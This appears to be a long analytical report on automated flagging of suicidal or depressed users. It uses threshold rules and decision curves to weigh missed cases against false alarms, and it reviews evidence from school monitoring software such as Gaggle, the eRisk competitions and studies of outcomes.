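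The same review also contains evidence that supports these programs. In one study, the 5% of patients with the highest scores accounted for 48% of the suicides over the next 90 days. A simulation that the reviewers cite found that, at a specificity of 95%, contacting and following up flagged patients could be cost-effective with a sensitivity as low as 17%. Cognitive behavioural therapy, which is more expensive, could be cost-effective with a sensitivity as low as 36%. Spittal and colleagues reply that a threshold this high misses more cases than it detects, and that many of the people it misses would have benefited from help.

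Their reply is strong for patients treated for self-harm, because a hospital can assess all of them, as the reviewers recommend. It is weaker for a platform, which could not offer every user time with a clinician. A precision of 6% may be enough for some responses but not for others.

### What moving the threshold does

Lowering the threshold reduces missed cases but increases false alarms. The table shows four thresholds for the hypothetical program, again with one million users, 5,000 of them in distress. It assumes that the scores of users in distress and the scores of other users follow bell curves with the same spread, which may not be true of real scores.

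| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correct flags | Missed cases | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 80% | 4,750 | 250 | 199,000 | 2% |
| Medium | 80% | 95% | 4,000 | 1,000 | 49,750 | 7% |
| High | 56% | 99% | 2,820 | 2,180 | 9,950 | 22% |
| Very high | 27% | 99.9% | 1,365 | 3,635 | 995 | 58% |

No threshold gives this program both few missed cases and few false alarms, even though its AUC is 0.96, which many papers would present as excellent. Choosing among the four rows requires judging how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm.

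### When a response is worth making

Doctors face the same choice when they are unsure whether a patient has a disease. Pauker and Kassirer set out a rule for it in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), and Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues restate the rule with two quantities in *The threshold model revisited* (2018). For flagging, *B* is how much better off the response leaves a person in distress, and *H* is how much worse off it leaves a person who is not in distress.

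Let *p* be the probability that a particular person is in distress. Responding brings an expected gain of *p* × B and an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × H. The gain is larger when

*p* > H ÷ (H + B)

Only the ratio of H to B matters, so the operator does not need to measure either in absolute units. The numbers below are invented, and the evidence on the real sizes of H and B is in the next two sections.

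For a helpline banner, let H be 1, the small annoyance of an unneeded message, and let B be 99. The threshold is then 1 ÷ (1 + 99), so the operator should show the banner to anyone with more than a 1% chance of being in distress. The hypothetical program's flags have 7% precision, which is high enough for this use.

For a welfare check, suppose an unneeded police visit is 100 times as bad as an unneeded banner, and a visit to someone in distress does 400 units of good on average, where one unit is the harm of an unneeded banner. The threshold is then 100 ÷ (100 + 400), or 20%. If the visit does only 100 units of good, the threshold rises to 50%. If it does no good, the threshold is 100%, which no probability can exceed, so the visit is never worth its harm, however accurate the program. If visits leave people in distress worse off, a more accurate program only sends police to more of the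 people they will harm.

B is much smaller than the harm of a death, because few missed cases end in death and a response may not prevent it. Any harm to people who are correctly flagged also lowers B. For a welfare check, B is an average that includes many people who were in no immediate danger and whom a visit could not have saved.

A different formula applies when a program predicts the event that the response is meant to prevent, such as a suicide attempt. Djulbegovic and colleagues argue that the first formula would count this event twice, once in the probability and once in the benefit. In this case, everyone who receives the response bears its harm, but it prevents only a share of the events. The response is worthwhile when a person's risk of the event exceeds the harm of the response divided by that share.

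*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and carries a 1% risk of an equally serious side effect. Only patients whose risk of a heart attack is above 10% should take it. If the drug cut the risk by a fifth, the threshold would be 5%. Similarly, if a phone call reduced the risk of a suicide attempt by a fifth and did as much harm as a 0.1% chance of an attempt, the threshold would be 0.5%. If the call had no effect on attempts, no level of risk would justify making it.

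### The least certain person flagged

The rule applies to each person separately, but a program's precision is an average over everyone flagged. An operator who compares the rule with the precision can end up responding to too many people.

In the table, the high threshold has a precision of 22%, which is above the 20% needed for a welfare check. But lowering the threshold from very high to high adds 1,455 correct flags and 8,955 false alarms, so only 14% of the additional people flagged are in distress. On the assumed numbers, visiting them does more harm than good. The overall precision is still above 20% because it includes the more certain cases. The operator should stop lowering the threshold when the next person to be flagged has a 20% chance of being in distress.

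The same applies to the banner. At the low threshold, precision is 2.3%, above 1%. But lowering the threshold from medium to low flags another 150,000 people, of whom only 750, or 0.5%, are in distress.

The operator therefore needs a trustworthy probability for each person, and a raw score may be very different from that probability. Suppose researchers train a program on equal numbers of suicidal and other posts, and it gives a post a score of 0.8. If that score is accurate for the training data, the odds that the post is suicidal are 4 to 1. On a site where 0.5% of posts are suicidal, and the posts differ in no other way, the odds are 4 to 199, a probability of about 2%. Vickers and colleagues make a related point about a cancer model. Dividing all its predictions by ten would leave the AUC unchanged, because every patient would keep the same place in the ranking, but a man with a 40%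 risk of cancer would be told his risk was 4% and might refuse a biopsy.

When a program gives only a yes or no, everyone flagged has the same estimated probability and precision is the best figure available.

### Weighing errors with decision curves

Decision curve analysis, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006, uses the threshold rule to compare programs. It counts correct flags and subtracts false alarms, after weighting the false alarms by the odds at the chosen threshold. At a threshold of 10% the odds are 1 to 9, so nine false alarms cancel one correct flag. The result is the *net benefit*:

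net benefit = sensitivity × base rate − (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate) × odds at the threshold

The analyst repeats the calculation over a range of thresholds, plots the results as a curve, and compares them with two simple policies, responding to everybody and responding to nobody. A net benefit of 3,500 per million users is as good as finding 3,500 people in distress with no false alarms. The net benefit per million users for the hypothetical program at its medium setting is as follows.

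| Probability at which a response becomes worthwhile | Respond to those flagged | Respond to everybody | Respond to nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3,950 | 4,000 | 0 |
| 1% | 3,500 | −5,050 | 0 |
| 5% | 1,380 | −47,370 | 0 |
| 20% | −8,440 | −243,750 | 0 |

If a response is so harmless that a 0.1% chance of distress justifies it, such as showing a helpline number, the operator should give it to everyone, which also removes the need to scan posts. If the response is justified only at a 1% or 5% chance, using the program is the best choice. If it is justified only at a 20% chance, as with sending police, responding to everyone the program flags is worse than doing nothing.

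People who disagree about the harms can use different rows of the same table. Vickers and colleagues recommend a program if it has the highest net benefit at every threshold that reasonable people might hold. In their prostate cancer example, they stop the curve at 20% because they think it unreasonable to require a higher risk of cancer before accepting a biopsy.

The method can also include the harm of scanning itself. An analyst asks what is the most people it would be acceptable to scan with a perfect program to find one true case, then subtracts one divided by that number from the net benefit. Someone willing to scan 1,000 people per case would subtract 1,000 from each figure in the first column, leaving 2,500 at the 1% threshold. Someone willing to scan only 200 would subtract 5,000, which would make the program worse than doing nothing at every threshold. This treats scanning without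 consent as a harm that benefits can outweigh, which people who think such scanning is wrong in itself would reject.

### The eRisk measure

Researchers who test early-detection programs often use a ready-made set of weights from eRisk, an annual competition. In eRisk, a program reads a Reddit user's discussions one at a time and decides after each whether to flag the user as depressed or wait, and it cannot withdraw a flag. The 2025 test covered 102 depressed users and 807 others (Parapar, Perez and colleagues, 2025, *Overview of eRisk at CLEF 2025*).

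The competition's main error measure is early risk detection error (ERDE), which Losada and Crestani proposed in 2016. It assigns a penalty of 1 to each missed case, 0.1296 to each false alarm, and between 0 and 1 to each correct flag, depending on how long it took. The final score is the average penalty over all users, so lower is better. In the version called ERDE50, the penalty for a correct flag is almost 0 after 8 discussions, 0.5 after 50, and practically the same as for a miss after 60. *Detecting Early Onset of Depression from Social Media Text* (2020) explains that the measure treats late detection as no detection because detecting a case late can have serious consequences.

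With these costs, B is 1 for an immediate correct flag and H is 0.1296, so the threshold is about 11.5%. After 50 discussions, B has halved and the threshold is about 21%. After 60, B is close to zero and almost no flag is worth raising. That is hard to defend for depression, which can last for years and is still treatable at that point. Parapar and colleagues list this steep rise among the measure's limitations, and since 2019 the organisers have also reported an F1 score with a gentler penalty for delay.

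The penalty for a false alarm in the 2017 data is the share of users who are depressed, not an estimate of harm. *Utilizing Neural Networks and Linguistic Metadata for Early Detection of Depression Indications* (2018) notes that researchers can adjust the penalties to suit the setting. Using the base rate gives useless programs similar scores, whether they flag everyone or almost nobody. In 2025, programs that flagged everyone scored 0.10 on ERDE50, and one that flagged almost nobody scored 0.11. These scores are consistent with a false-alarm penalty of about 0.112, the share of depressed users in that year's data. A false alarm is therefore penalized less when depression is rarer in the dataset, although a person who is wrongly flagged is harmed just as much.

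Programs with the same score can also make very different errors. Two of the 2025 entries scored 0.03. Based on their published precision and sensitivity, one missed about 6 depressed users and wrongly flagged about 29 others, while the second missed about 21 and wrongly flagged about 95. The second matched the first's score because it flagged people sooner, typically after two discussions instead of eight.

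In the 2026 results, which program ranks higher can depend on how missed cases are weighed against false alarms. *Snugi-AI-v2 @ eRisk 2026 Task 2* (Chiu, 2026) lists the best entry from each team. HUGETIME's program, which had the highest F1 score, had a precision of 0.80 and a calculated sensitivity of about 0.86. DeepCare's program had a precision of 0.95 but a sensitivity of only about 0.57. For every 100 depressed users, HUGETIME's program found about 30 more than DeepCare's and raised about 19 more false alarms. By the net benefit formula, DeepCare's program is better only when a response requires a probability of depression above roughly 60%.

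Some errors would remain at any sensible threshold. In validation tests of Chiu's programs, three depressed users never scored above 0.30, even after hundreds of discussions. Nine users in the comparison group scored above 0.97 in every version because they wrote with empathy about depression, describing other people's experiences or their own past episodes. A threshold low enough to catch the three would wrongly flag many more people, and one high enough to avoid flagging the nine would miss most depressed users.

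### Who chooses the weights

In the medical version of the rule, the doctor and patient set the weights together. A patient with young children may accept many unneeded biopsies to avoid missing a cancer, while an older patient who dislikes surgery may not. Djulbegovic and colleagues include these preferences in the formula by multiplying the harm of treatment by the value the patient places on it.

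*A Fair and Transparent Framework for Speech-Based Depression Detection* (2026) proposes that clinical experts decide how much weight to give each type of error in each application. Its comparison of men and women weights both errors equally, which implies a threshold of 50%, but it recommends giving missed cases more weight in future use. Clinicians know more than engineers about untreated depression, but they may know less about how an unneeded alert affects someone who has never been a patient, or that person's family.

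On a social network, company staff set one threshold for millions of people, and those who would bear the false alarms have no say. Vickers and colleagues describe a doctor who would do no more than 10 biopsies to find one serious cancer, which is the same as a threshold of 10%. The company or researchers could similarly ask users, including people who have had suicidal thoughts, how many unneeded police visits they would accept for each visit to someone in danger. An answer of four would mean a threshold of 20%.

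## What false alarms cost the people flagged

In the threshold rule, H is the harm that a response does to someone who is not in distress. The evidence on the size of this harm is mostly individual cases and a few counts, with most of the counts coming from American schools. The person flagged may face questioning, exposure or a police visit. Others who hear about it may stop writing freely, and staff who handle alerts have less time for students who need help.

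School monitoring software scans what students write on school accounts and school-issued devices, including essays, emails, chats and searches. It covers schoolwork and private messages far more than public posts, so it may make different errors than a program that scans Reddit or Instagram. A school can also call a student out of class, which a social media company cannot. But state laws let journalists request records from public school districts, so outsiders know more about these alerts than about those of any social network.

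### The count in Lawrence, Kansas

The school district in Lawrence, Kansas, began using software from the company Gaggle in November 2023. About 1,500 American districts use it to monitor some six million students. The software picks out worrying material, and the company's reviewers check it before anyone alerts the school.

Lurye (2025), in *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, analysed the Lawrence school district's records for the Associated Press. Gaggle alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including over 200 false alarms from homework.

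The two-thirds figure may not hold for distress alerts, because the count also includes alerts for nudity, violence, drugs and swearing. The Washington Post's *AI safety tool sparks student backlash after flagging art as porn* (2025) lists some of the words that set off the software, including "sex", "drunk" and "bomb" as well as terms related to self-harm. Both news reports give a single total for non-issues, so they don't show how many of the distress alerts were wrong.

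Gaggle's categories also mix distress alerts with other kinds. Budington's *Gaggle audits by Kansas' USD 497* includes the district's description of the two levels of alert. "Questionable content" combines references to suicide and self-harm that show no imminent threat with cyberbullying, pornography and violent stories. "Possible student situations" are imminent threats of any kind, to the student or to others. In Owasso, Oklahoma, 281 of the nearly 1,000 alerts in one school year concerned suicide. If Lawrence had a similar mix, its distress alerts could have been much more or much less accurate than the overall figure suggests.

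"Non-issue" is also only a reference label assigned by school officials. A student who told an assistant principal that a line about dying was a joke might end up in that group even if it wasn't. Some incidents outside the group ended with a teacher reprimanding a student for their choice of words, which does not make them correct detections of distress.

### Questioning and blocked messages

For many students, a false alarm means a conversation with an adult. One student in Lawrence wrote that they were "gonna die" because they had run a fitness test in Crocs, and administrators questioned them about it. Another student had to explain that she was writing about a fly when she told her grandmother in an email "I wanted to kill". A kind adult could clear up either mistake in a few minutes and do little harm.

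Software mistook a portrait of two girls in tank tops for child pornography and deleted it from the account of Opal Morris, then a student at Lawrence High School. She told The Washington Post that security guards pulled her out of class and that the questioning was "very accusatory in the beginning". Because the flag was for nudity, her case is weak evidence of how schools treat students flagged for distress, who are more likely to see a counsellor than a guard.

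Natasha Torkzaban's case is closer to distress detection. She was editing a friend's college application essay when the software flagged her because the essay contained the words "mental health". It also flagged other students' application essays. A Lawrence school board member said some early alerts were about students describing past struggles. A program that cannot tell past trouble from present danger will flag people for writing about their recovery.

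A flag can also stop a message from arriving. The district told Budington that the service temporarily blocked items in the most urgent category while someone contacted an administrator. Students allege in a lawsuit that Gaggle frequently intercepts messages asking teachers, counsellors or parents for help with their mental health (Lawrence Journal-World, *Lawrence school district sued in federal court*, 2025). If so, the software sometimes delays the help it is supposed to bring. Nobody has proved the allegation in court, but Gaggle has blocked harmless email. It intercepted the district's reply when Suzana Kennedy, a former student editor, asked for a report of the material it had flagged.

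### The Lawrence lawsuit

Nine current and former students sued the district in August 2025. They argue that scanning every student's files without suspicion violates the Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches, and the First, which protects speech. They want damages and a court order to stop the monitoring.

The district then replaced Gaggle with ManagedMethods, a similar service, without a public vote, and argued that the change should end the case. The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence school district must answer record requests from plaintiffs* reports that Judge Kathryn Vratil rejected this argument in April 2026 because the district had changed its supplier but not its behaviour. Vratil let both constitutional claims against the district continue, but removed the school board and two school administrators as defendants. She also dismissed the claims of students who had graduated,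 because the district no longer monitors them.

The district denies violating the First Amendment and argues that the flagged material was not protected speech (Lawrence Journal-World). It also relies on the Children's Internet Protection Act, a federal law that requires schools to keep harmful material off their devices. The deputy superintendent cited this law in 2024 when refusing a parent's request to opt a child out of Gaggle (Lawrence Journal-World, *Students allege continued unconstitutional AI digital monitoring*, 2025).

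Student journalists won a related dispute over public records after waiting months for a proper answer to their request for contracts and emails about the switch to ManagedMethods. Schneider (2026), in *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit*, reports that Vratil ordered the district to pay more than $113,000 of the students' legal fees. The main case was still going on at the end of September 2026. Lawrence Journal-World's *Federal judge orders Lawrence school district to pay attorney fees to students* (2026) gives a trial date of 4 January 2027.

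The trial may not settle how often the alerts are wrong, because the case is as much about consent as about false alarms. The students' main complaint is that the district searches everyone without suspicion. This objection would hold even if the software never made a mistake.

### Exposure in Vancouver and Durham

Reporters from the Seattle Times and the Associated Press asked the school district in Vancouver, Washington, what kind of writing set off its Gaggle alerts. Officials sent links to screenshots, not realising the files had no password. The reporters could read almost 3,500 student documents with the names still on them, including writing about depression, suicide, addiction, bullying and eating disorders (Bryan and Lurye, 2025, *Why does my boyfriend hit me?*). The district apologised.

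Gaggle deliberately did not require a password. It said that school staff often receive alerts on their phones late at night, and a login would slow them down. After the reporters' discovery, the company began to require a password after 72 hours, which limits the exposure but still leaves each file open until then.

Alerts flagged nearly 2,200 students, about 10% of the district's enrolment, between October 2023 and October 2024. At one arts school, they flagged about one in four students. The false alarms included an essay about consent and a silly chat between friends.

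In this case the students whom the software had flagged correctly probably had the most to lose. A stranger learns little from a silly chat compared with an account of a suicide attempt, which the writer may have told nobody about. Better accuracy would have left a smaller collection of files with a higher share of painful ones, without reducing this harm.

The documents also potentially outed to school staff at least six students who had written about being gay, being transgender or struggling with gender dysphoria. Gay and transgender students are more likely than their classmates to have depression and suicidal thoughts, and many look for support online. Software that searches for distress is therefore likely to flag their writing more often, and the passage that explains their distress may also reveal a sexuality or gender identity they had kept private.

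In Durham, North Carolina, an advocate told the school board that one of Gaggle's self-harm alerts had outed a student to an unsupportive family. This account is second-hand, and the alert may well have been right about the self-harm. Another Durham student wrote something private for an assignment after a teacher, who did not know the school was testing Gaggle, promised confidentiality. The software alerted school officials, and a classmate said the student felt "blindsided". The board voted to stop using Gaggle in 2023, although most staff had said in surveys that it was helpful.

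### Police visits and involuntary treatment

A New York Times investigation of school monitoring described how police woke a family in the middle of the night because of something their daughter had typed on a school laptop, which was a poem she had written years earlier. Techdirt's *Always-On School Surveillance Tech Is Sending Cops To Deal With At-Risk Students*, which quotes the investigation, reports that the officers saw within minutes that it was a false alarm, but the visit left the girl "profoundly shaken". Reason's *Does Spying on Laptops Really Prevent High School Suicides?* (2024) reports the father's complaint that the school had sent people with guns instead of a social worker.

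The school counsellor told the mother she had felt she had no choice, because she could not have forgiven herself if the girl had come to harm. Staff who receive an alert at night may feel personally responsible for a missed case, while the family suffers the consequences of a false alarm. This pushes staff to call the police at a lower probability of danger than the threshold rule would justify.

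Facebook's system has produced similar visits on a much larger scale. MPR News' *Facebook increasingly reliant on A.I. to predict suicide risk* (2018) calculated that the company's software was prompting about ten calls to emergency services a day, not counting those that began with a user's report. If a quarter of those calls were unneeded, police or paramedics would have visited more than 800 people a year unnecessarily. The true share is unknown, partly because Facebook seldom learned what responders found.

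The New York Times reviewed four police reports on Facebook's alerts (Advisory Board, 2019). In one case, an officer found the woman Facebook had flagged, and she denied having suicidal thoughts. The officer believed she might harm herself anyway, told her she must go to hospital either voluntarily or in custody, and drove her there. The flag may still have been right, since people sometimes hide such thoughts, but her post led to a psychiatric evaluation that she had no real chance to refuse.

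According to Advisory Board, experts have warned that Facebook's alerts could lead to arrests or shootings, or could themselves trigger a suicide. It does not report that any of these had happened.

Officers in Polk County, Florida, told public meetings that the school safety program had received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years and that these led to 72 involuntary hospitalisation cases, about one for every seven alerts. The state's Baker Act lets the authorities require a mental health evaluation of someone who poses a risk to themselves or others. Some of the 72 students may have been in serious danger, so not all of them were necessarily false alarms. But at that rate, an alert can quite often lead to the most intrusive response.

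Sam Boyd, an attorney with the Southern Poverty Law Center, told Lurye that a very high number of children remember an involuntary examination as traumatic and damaging. This is a lawyer's impression, not a study of those 72 students. If it is right, the response can harm even students whom the software flagged correctly, which lowers B as well as raising H.

The harshest outcome in Lurye's report followed a flag for a threat, not for distress. Police in Tennessee arrested a 13-year-old girl over an offensive joke about killing Mexicans that she made in a chat with classmates. Her parents say that officers strip-searched her and that she spent a night in a cell. State law requires schools to report threats of mass violence to the police, and no comparable rule applied to the distress cases above. Still, her school used Gaggle too, and many districts use the same software and staff to detect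 both threats and distress.

Education Week (2019) quotes Margolis, an executive at the monitoring company Social Sentinel, as calling critics' focus on false positives unfair because the harms are so small compared with the benefits. Margolis gave the example of a college student who had threatened on Twitter to shoot a professor over an early exam. Police arrested the student, who said he had meant no harm, so it is unclear whether the case was a correct detection or a false alarm.

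Reports from people, as well as software, can lead to unneeded police visits. Alicia Raimundo, who had survived a suicide attempt years before, posted the lyrics of a rock song on Facebook. An acquaintance reported the post, and police spent two hours in her hotel room (The Ringer).

### People who change what they write

Opponents of flagging without consent predict self-censorship, and several students describe it. At Lawrence High, students writing emails or presentations would ask each other, "Will this get Gaggled?" Zoe Reiland, a student in Owasso who had not been flagged, told Bryan and Lurye, "I was too scared to be curious." After learning about the software, she stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, including questions about her menstrual period.

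Detection systems can make people worry about what they post publicly. Claire Kooyman, a Facebook user in Colorado, told The Daily Dot that she had used her page to reach friends when she was struggling with depression and anxiety. After Facebook introduced its detection system, she worried about what to share and about being placed on an involuntary hold.

It is harder to tell whether a false alarm makes someone less likely to seek help later. The Future of Privacy Forum (2021), a research and advocacy group, argues that students who fear being flagged may hesitate to search for support on school devices. This is plausible, and a Vancouver counsellor said that students "find a workaround" once they know the software is flagging them. But students who switch to a personal phone may still be looking for help where the school can't see it. The students who spoke to reporters or joined the lawsuit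 were also probably more upset than most.

In the Highline district near Seattle, a middle school student who may have been a victim of trafficking typed messages knowing that a staff member would see them through the district's monitoring. The former superintendent described this as the student's way of asking for help.

To learn which reaction is more common, researchers could survey students before a school introduces monitoring and again a year later, asking whether they would tell a counsellor about suicidal thoughts. They could then compare the change among students who were falsely flagged with the change among students who were not, and with the change among students at similar schools without monitoring.

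### The time of the people who respond

Lawrence's staff were unprepared for the number of alerts. According to the Lawrence Journal-World's *New security system that monitors students’ computer use has ‘inundated’ district*, the software made 408 detections in about its first month. Of these, 188 became alerts, and only nine were urgent. Many alerts came outside working hours, and the superintendent apologised to staff. Some mental health staff on the contact lists had not been trained and did not know what the messages were. State law required a parent's consent before a mental health evaluation, so staff could do little about an alert until they had spoken to the family.

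Alerts remained a burden in Neosho, Missouri, where the school district's director of counselling, Talmage Clubbs, told the New York Times that they took up about a quarter of his working hours and about a third of other counsellors' time. One morning, an administrator there found 26 alerts about students who had been researching suicide for a class.

A counsellor who spends 12 hours of a 36-hour week on alerts has 24 hours left for everyone else, including distressed students who never typed anything on a school laptop. Some of the 12 hours go to students who need help, so false alarms take up only part of that time, but nobody has published the split. The load varies a great deal. A counsellor in Vancouver reported three or four alerts a month, which is manageable. Vancouver paid $328,036 for three years of the software, about the cost of employing one extra counsellor.

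While Gaggle produced those 408 detections, the Lawrence district's previous content filter, which was still running, generated 546,572 keyword detections. A district spokesperson said that a large majority were false because the filter could not read context. Gaggle looks like a great improvement on the old filter, but it still adds hundreds of interruptions compared with no monitoring.

### When a false alarm identifies someone at risk

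The strongest counter-evidence on false alarms comes from a Norwegian study, *Are false positives in suicide classification models a risk group?*, in which Haghish, Laeng and Czajkowski (2023) asked whether adolescents whom a program wrongly classed as having attempted suicide were at higher risk later.

Researchers used a 1992 survey of 11,369 adolescents that covered topics including depression, anxiety, loneliness, school, family and smoking. It also asked, "Have you ever tried to take your own life", and about 8% of those who answered said yes. The researchers trained a program on 70% of the sample to identify these people from their other answers, then tested it on the rest, where its AUC was 0.89. A false positive was someone who had answered no but whom the program classed as having made an attempt.

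In a second survey in 1994, the participants who could be followed up answered the same question. The false positives were more likely to report a first attempt than the people the program had correctly left unflagged. Their risk was 2.96 times as high with the threshold set for 60% specificity and 7.22 times as high at 97.5%.

The increase makes sense because a high threshold flags only those who most resemble people who have attempted suicide. At that level, the false positives scored similarly to them on depression, suicidal thoughts and anxiety. Haghish and colleagues conclude that suicide prevention programs should include these adolescents instead of treating them as mere errors.

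The result weakens the idea that responding to a false alarm is always a waste. Many of these adolescents might have welcomed an offer of support. But a relative risk alone doesn't show how many people come to harm. If 2% of the unflagged group reported a first suicide attempt within two years (an invented figure), a relative risk of 7.22 would mean that about 14% of the false positives did too. The other 86% would not have reported one, so a friendly conversation is much easier to justify for such a group than a police visit.

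Some of the apparent risk may also come from how people answered. The question covered any attempt, ever, so an adolescent who had made an attempt before 1992 but hid it in the first survey would count as a false positive then, and as a new case if they admitted it in 1994. In such cases the program would have correctly detected a past attempt rather than predicted a later one.

The larger difficulty is applying the finding to online text. The Norwegian program used people's own ratings of their loneliness, anxiety and depression, and those it wrongly flagged resembled people in trouble. When a program flags an email about a fly, it has misclassified a sentence, and there is no reason to expect the writer to be at higher risk. Programs that analyze posts make both kinds of mistake. Zuromski and colleagues' false alarms, for instance, were posts that mentioned depression, trauma or bullying,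 and the people who wrote them may well have resembled the Norwegian group. Researchers could check whether the finding applies to posts by giving everyone flagged in one month a clinical questionnaire, and repeating it a year later with a comparison group.

### Why many school staff accept the errors

Many of the people who receive alerts think the false ones are worth it. Chele Pierce, a counsellor at a Vancouver high school, told Bryan and Lurye that an alert gives her a chance to meet a student she may not know and build a relationship, so even a false alarm can be useful to her. Another counsellor in the district said that families often don't know about a problem until the school contacts them.

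One serious case can outweigh many false alarms for the person who handled it. The Pitch's *Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides* describes a counsellor who had doubted the software but changed her mind after an alert. She could not reach the student's parents, so she drove to the home and found the student in danger. The Lawrence school board knew about the early problems with Gaggle when it renewed the contract in July 2024 by six votes to one, and the superintendent said the software had helped save lives (Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school board approves renewal of Gaggle software* (2024)).

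These staff have seen what happens after alerts, which most critics have not, and their experience deserves weight. But they are less able to judge the harm to students. After a ten-minute talk that the counsellor found pleasant, the student may remember learning that someone had been reading their essays. The principal's office called in Bryn Foster, a Vancouver student, over a mildly violent short story. She was glad that the school was being safe but thought it could be "a bit much".

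### The missing error rates

Lurye reports that companies that sell monitoring software do not disclose their false-alarm rates, so the public learns them only when a school district tracks its own alerts. According to Gaggle's *2025 Student Safety Report* (2025), the company's reviewers read more than 8.7 million items in the 2024–25 school year and passed on 482,203 incidents to schools, about one in 18. The report includes the number of lives Gaggle says it helped to save, but not the number of those incidents that turned out to be non-issues.

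If two-thirds of one company's alerts were unneeded, as in Lawrence, American schools would have dealt with about 320,000 unneeded alerts from that company in a year. But Lawrence's rate may not be typical, because its count began with the software's troubled launch and the district later changed the settings to reduce false alerts.

In 2024, Budington asked the Lawrence district for any audits of the software's effectiveness or bias. The district had none and forwarded the request to Gaggle, which said it could not answer fully because of intellectual property concerns. Gaggle pointed instead to a survey in which 95% of its users said the product helped keep students safe. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation, has sued a Texas district that refuses to reveal even which keywords and websites it monitors. The district argues that disclosure would endanger its network.

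Gaggle could publish the share of alerts that schools later judged mistaken without revealing how its software works. Schools already have most of the information. A district could record for each alert whether it concerned distress, violence or nudity, what staff found when they spoke to the student, and whether police became involved. Asking the student a month later whether the response had helped would take little extra work, and it would give the first direct estimate of H for the students flagged.

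## What missed cases cost and whether alerts prevent harm

In the threshold rule, B is the benefit of responding to someone in distress, which is also what that person loses when nobody responds. Better software can prevent only some of these losses, depending on why the person was missed.

### Three ways to miss someone

Some people never write about their distress where software could find it. *Suicide Communication on Social Media and Its Psychological Mechanisms* reports a survey of 989 users of Weibo, a Chinese site similar to Twitter. Only 119 (12%) said they had told others there in the past year that they wanted to kill themselves, and 82 of those answered "sometimes", the lowest level above "never".

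The 119 users who had posted explicitly about suicidal thoughts had stronger ones than the rest, averaging 14.5 on a scale from 8 to 32, compared with 11.1. But the other group was seven times as large. If scores in each group followed a bell curve, about 60 of the users who had posted and about 100 of those who had not would score above 14.5. On this rough estimate, more than half of the users with high scores had said nothing explicit on Weibo.

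The model that best explained who posted included suicidal thoughts, depression, anxiety and stress, and how much people used blogs and online forums. Suicidal thoughts alone did not explain this well. Men and women posted at about the same rate. The sample was recruited through invitations on Weibo and contained more educated men than the site as a whole, so 12% is not a reliable estimate for all users.

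Distress can also show in what someone reads. According to LSE's *Coroner finds social media contributed to 14-year-old Molly Russell’s death* (2022), the inquest heard that Molly had viewed large amounts of graphic material about self-harm, depression and suicide on Instagram and Pinterest. The coroner, Andrew Walker, attributed her death to self-harm and named two things that were affecting her at the time, depression and "the negative effects of online content". Because this conclusion concerns what the platforms showed her, rather than software overlooking something she wrote, her death is weak evidence for scanning teenagers' posts.

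Other people do write about their distress, but a program or a reviewer mistakes the post for something harmless. The LSE article gives the example of a photo of a teenager gazing upwards after dark, captioned "I just want to be one with the stars". Software would probably ignore it, although it could be a warning sign in someone who has been viewing a lot of self-harm material. *Characterizing Online Activities Contributing to Suicide Mortality among Youth* (2025), a study of young people who had died by suicide, also calls for prevention work that responds to less explicit signs.

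Better software can reduce this kind of miss. The blogging site Tumblr offers help to users who search for any of more than 1,300 terms, including deliberate misspellings and slang such as "sewer-slide" (*Single-Session Interventions Embedded Within Tumblr*). Such lists need constant updating because users invent new terms to get around them.

Finally, researchers would count flagging the right person as a correct detection even if nobody then helped, though that person may be no better off than if the program had missed them. About 3,800 people a month complete an anonymous self-test for suicidal thoughts on the website of 113, the Dutch suicide prevention helpline. Of these, 70% score high, but fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline, according to *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues, 2024). Making the test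 more accurate would not bring more of them to that page.

### What a miss costs

Suppose a program misses 1,000 people with suicidal thoughts, and 150 of them attempt suicide in the following year. If the response to an alert would have prevented one attempt in ten, detecting these people would have prevented 15 attempts and given the others whatever comfort the response provides. If the response would have prevented none, all 150 attempts would have happened anyway.

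When a missed case leads to a death, the harm extends beyond the person who died. *Teen Suicide and the Outcomes of Surviving Peers*, a working paper based on records from South Carolina, found that a schoolmate's death by suicide raised a student's chance of a self-harm diagnosis by nearly 50%. Deaths from assaults and transport accidents had no comparable effect. Counting only the benefit to the person flagged therefore underestimates B for any response that prevents deaths.

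A missed case can also leave someone worse off than having no software, because parents or teachers may relax when no alert comes. Many parents already know little about their child's distress. *Exploring Parents’ Immediate Reactions to Digital Suicide Risk Alerts* (2025) cites earlier studies in which 35% to 43% of young people with a history of suicidal thoughts or self-harm had never told their parents.

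Suppose a mother thinks there is a 20% chance that her son has suicidal thoughts. If a program with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity scans everything he writes and sends no alert, she can reasonably lower her estimate to 5%. But if it scans only his school laptop and he confides in friends on his phone, the lack of an alert is almost no evidence, and her estimate should stay at about 20%. If she stops asking him how he is, the software has made things worse. *Parent Guardian Communication Resources*, from the school monitoring company GoGuardian, warns parents that its product cannot detect every student at risk. It is unknown how many parents relax anyway.

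### The Beacon study

GoGuardian's Beacon analyses students' activity on school devices and alerts staff to signs of suicide risk, self-harm or threats of violence. *A National Evaluation of GoGuardian Beacon and Youth Suicide Trends*, a 2025 preprint, is the most direct attempt so far to test whether such software reduces deaths. It compares 65 American counties with sustained Beacon use to 1,236 others from 2018 to 2022. The two groups had similar youth suicide rates before the pandemic. In 2021 and 2022, the average rate was 26.4% lower in the Beacon counties than in the others, and the gap remained statistically significant after adjustment for demographic and regional differences.

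The study uses a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the other counties from the change in the Beacon counties. In an invented example that matches the published gap, both groups start with 10 deaths a year per 100,000 young people. The rate then rises by 1 to 11 in the other counties and falls by 1.9 to 8.1 in the Beacon counties, so the estimated effect is 2.9 fewer deaths per 100,000. A before-and-after comparison of the Beacon counties alone would have given an estimate of only 1.9.

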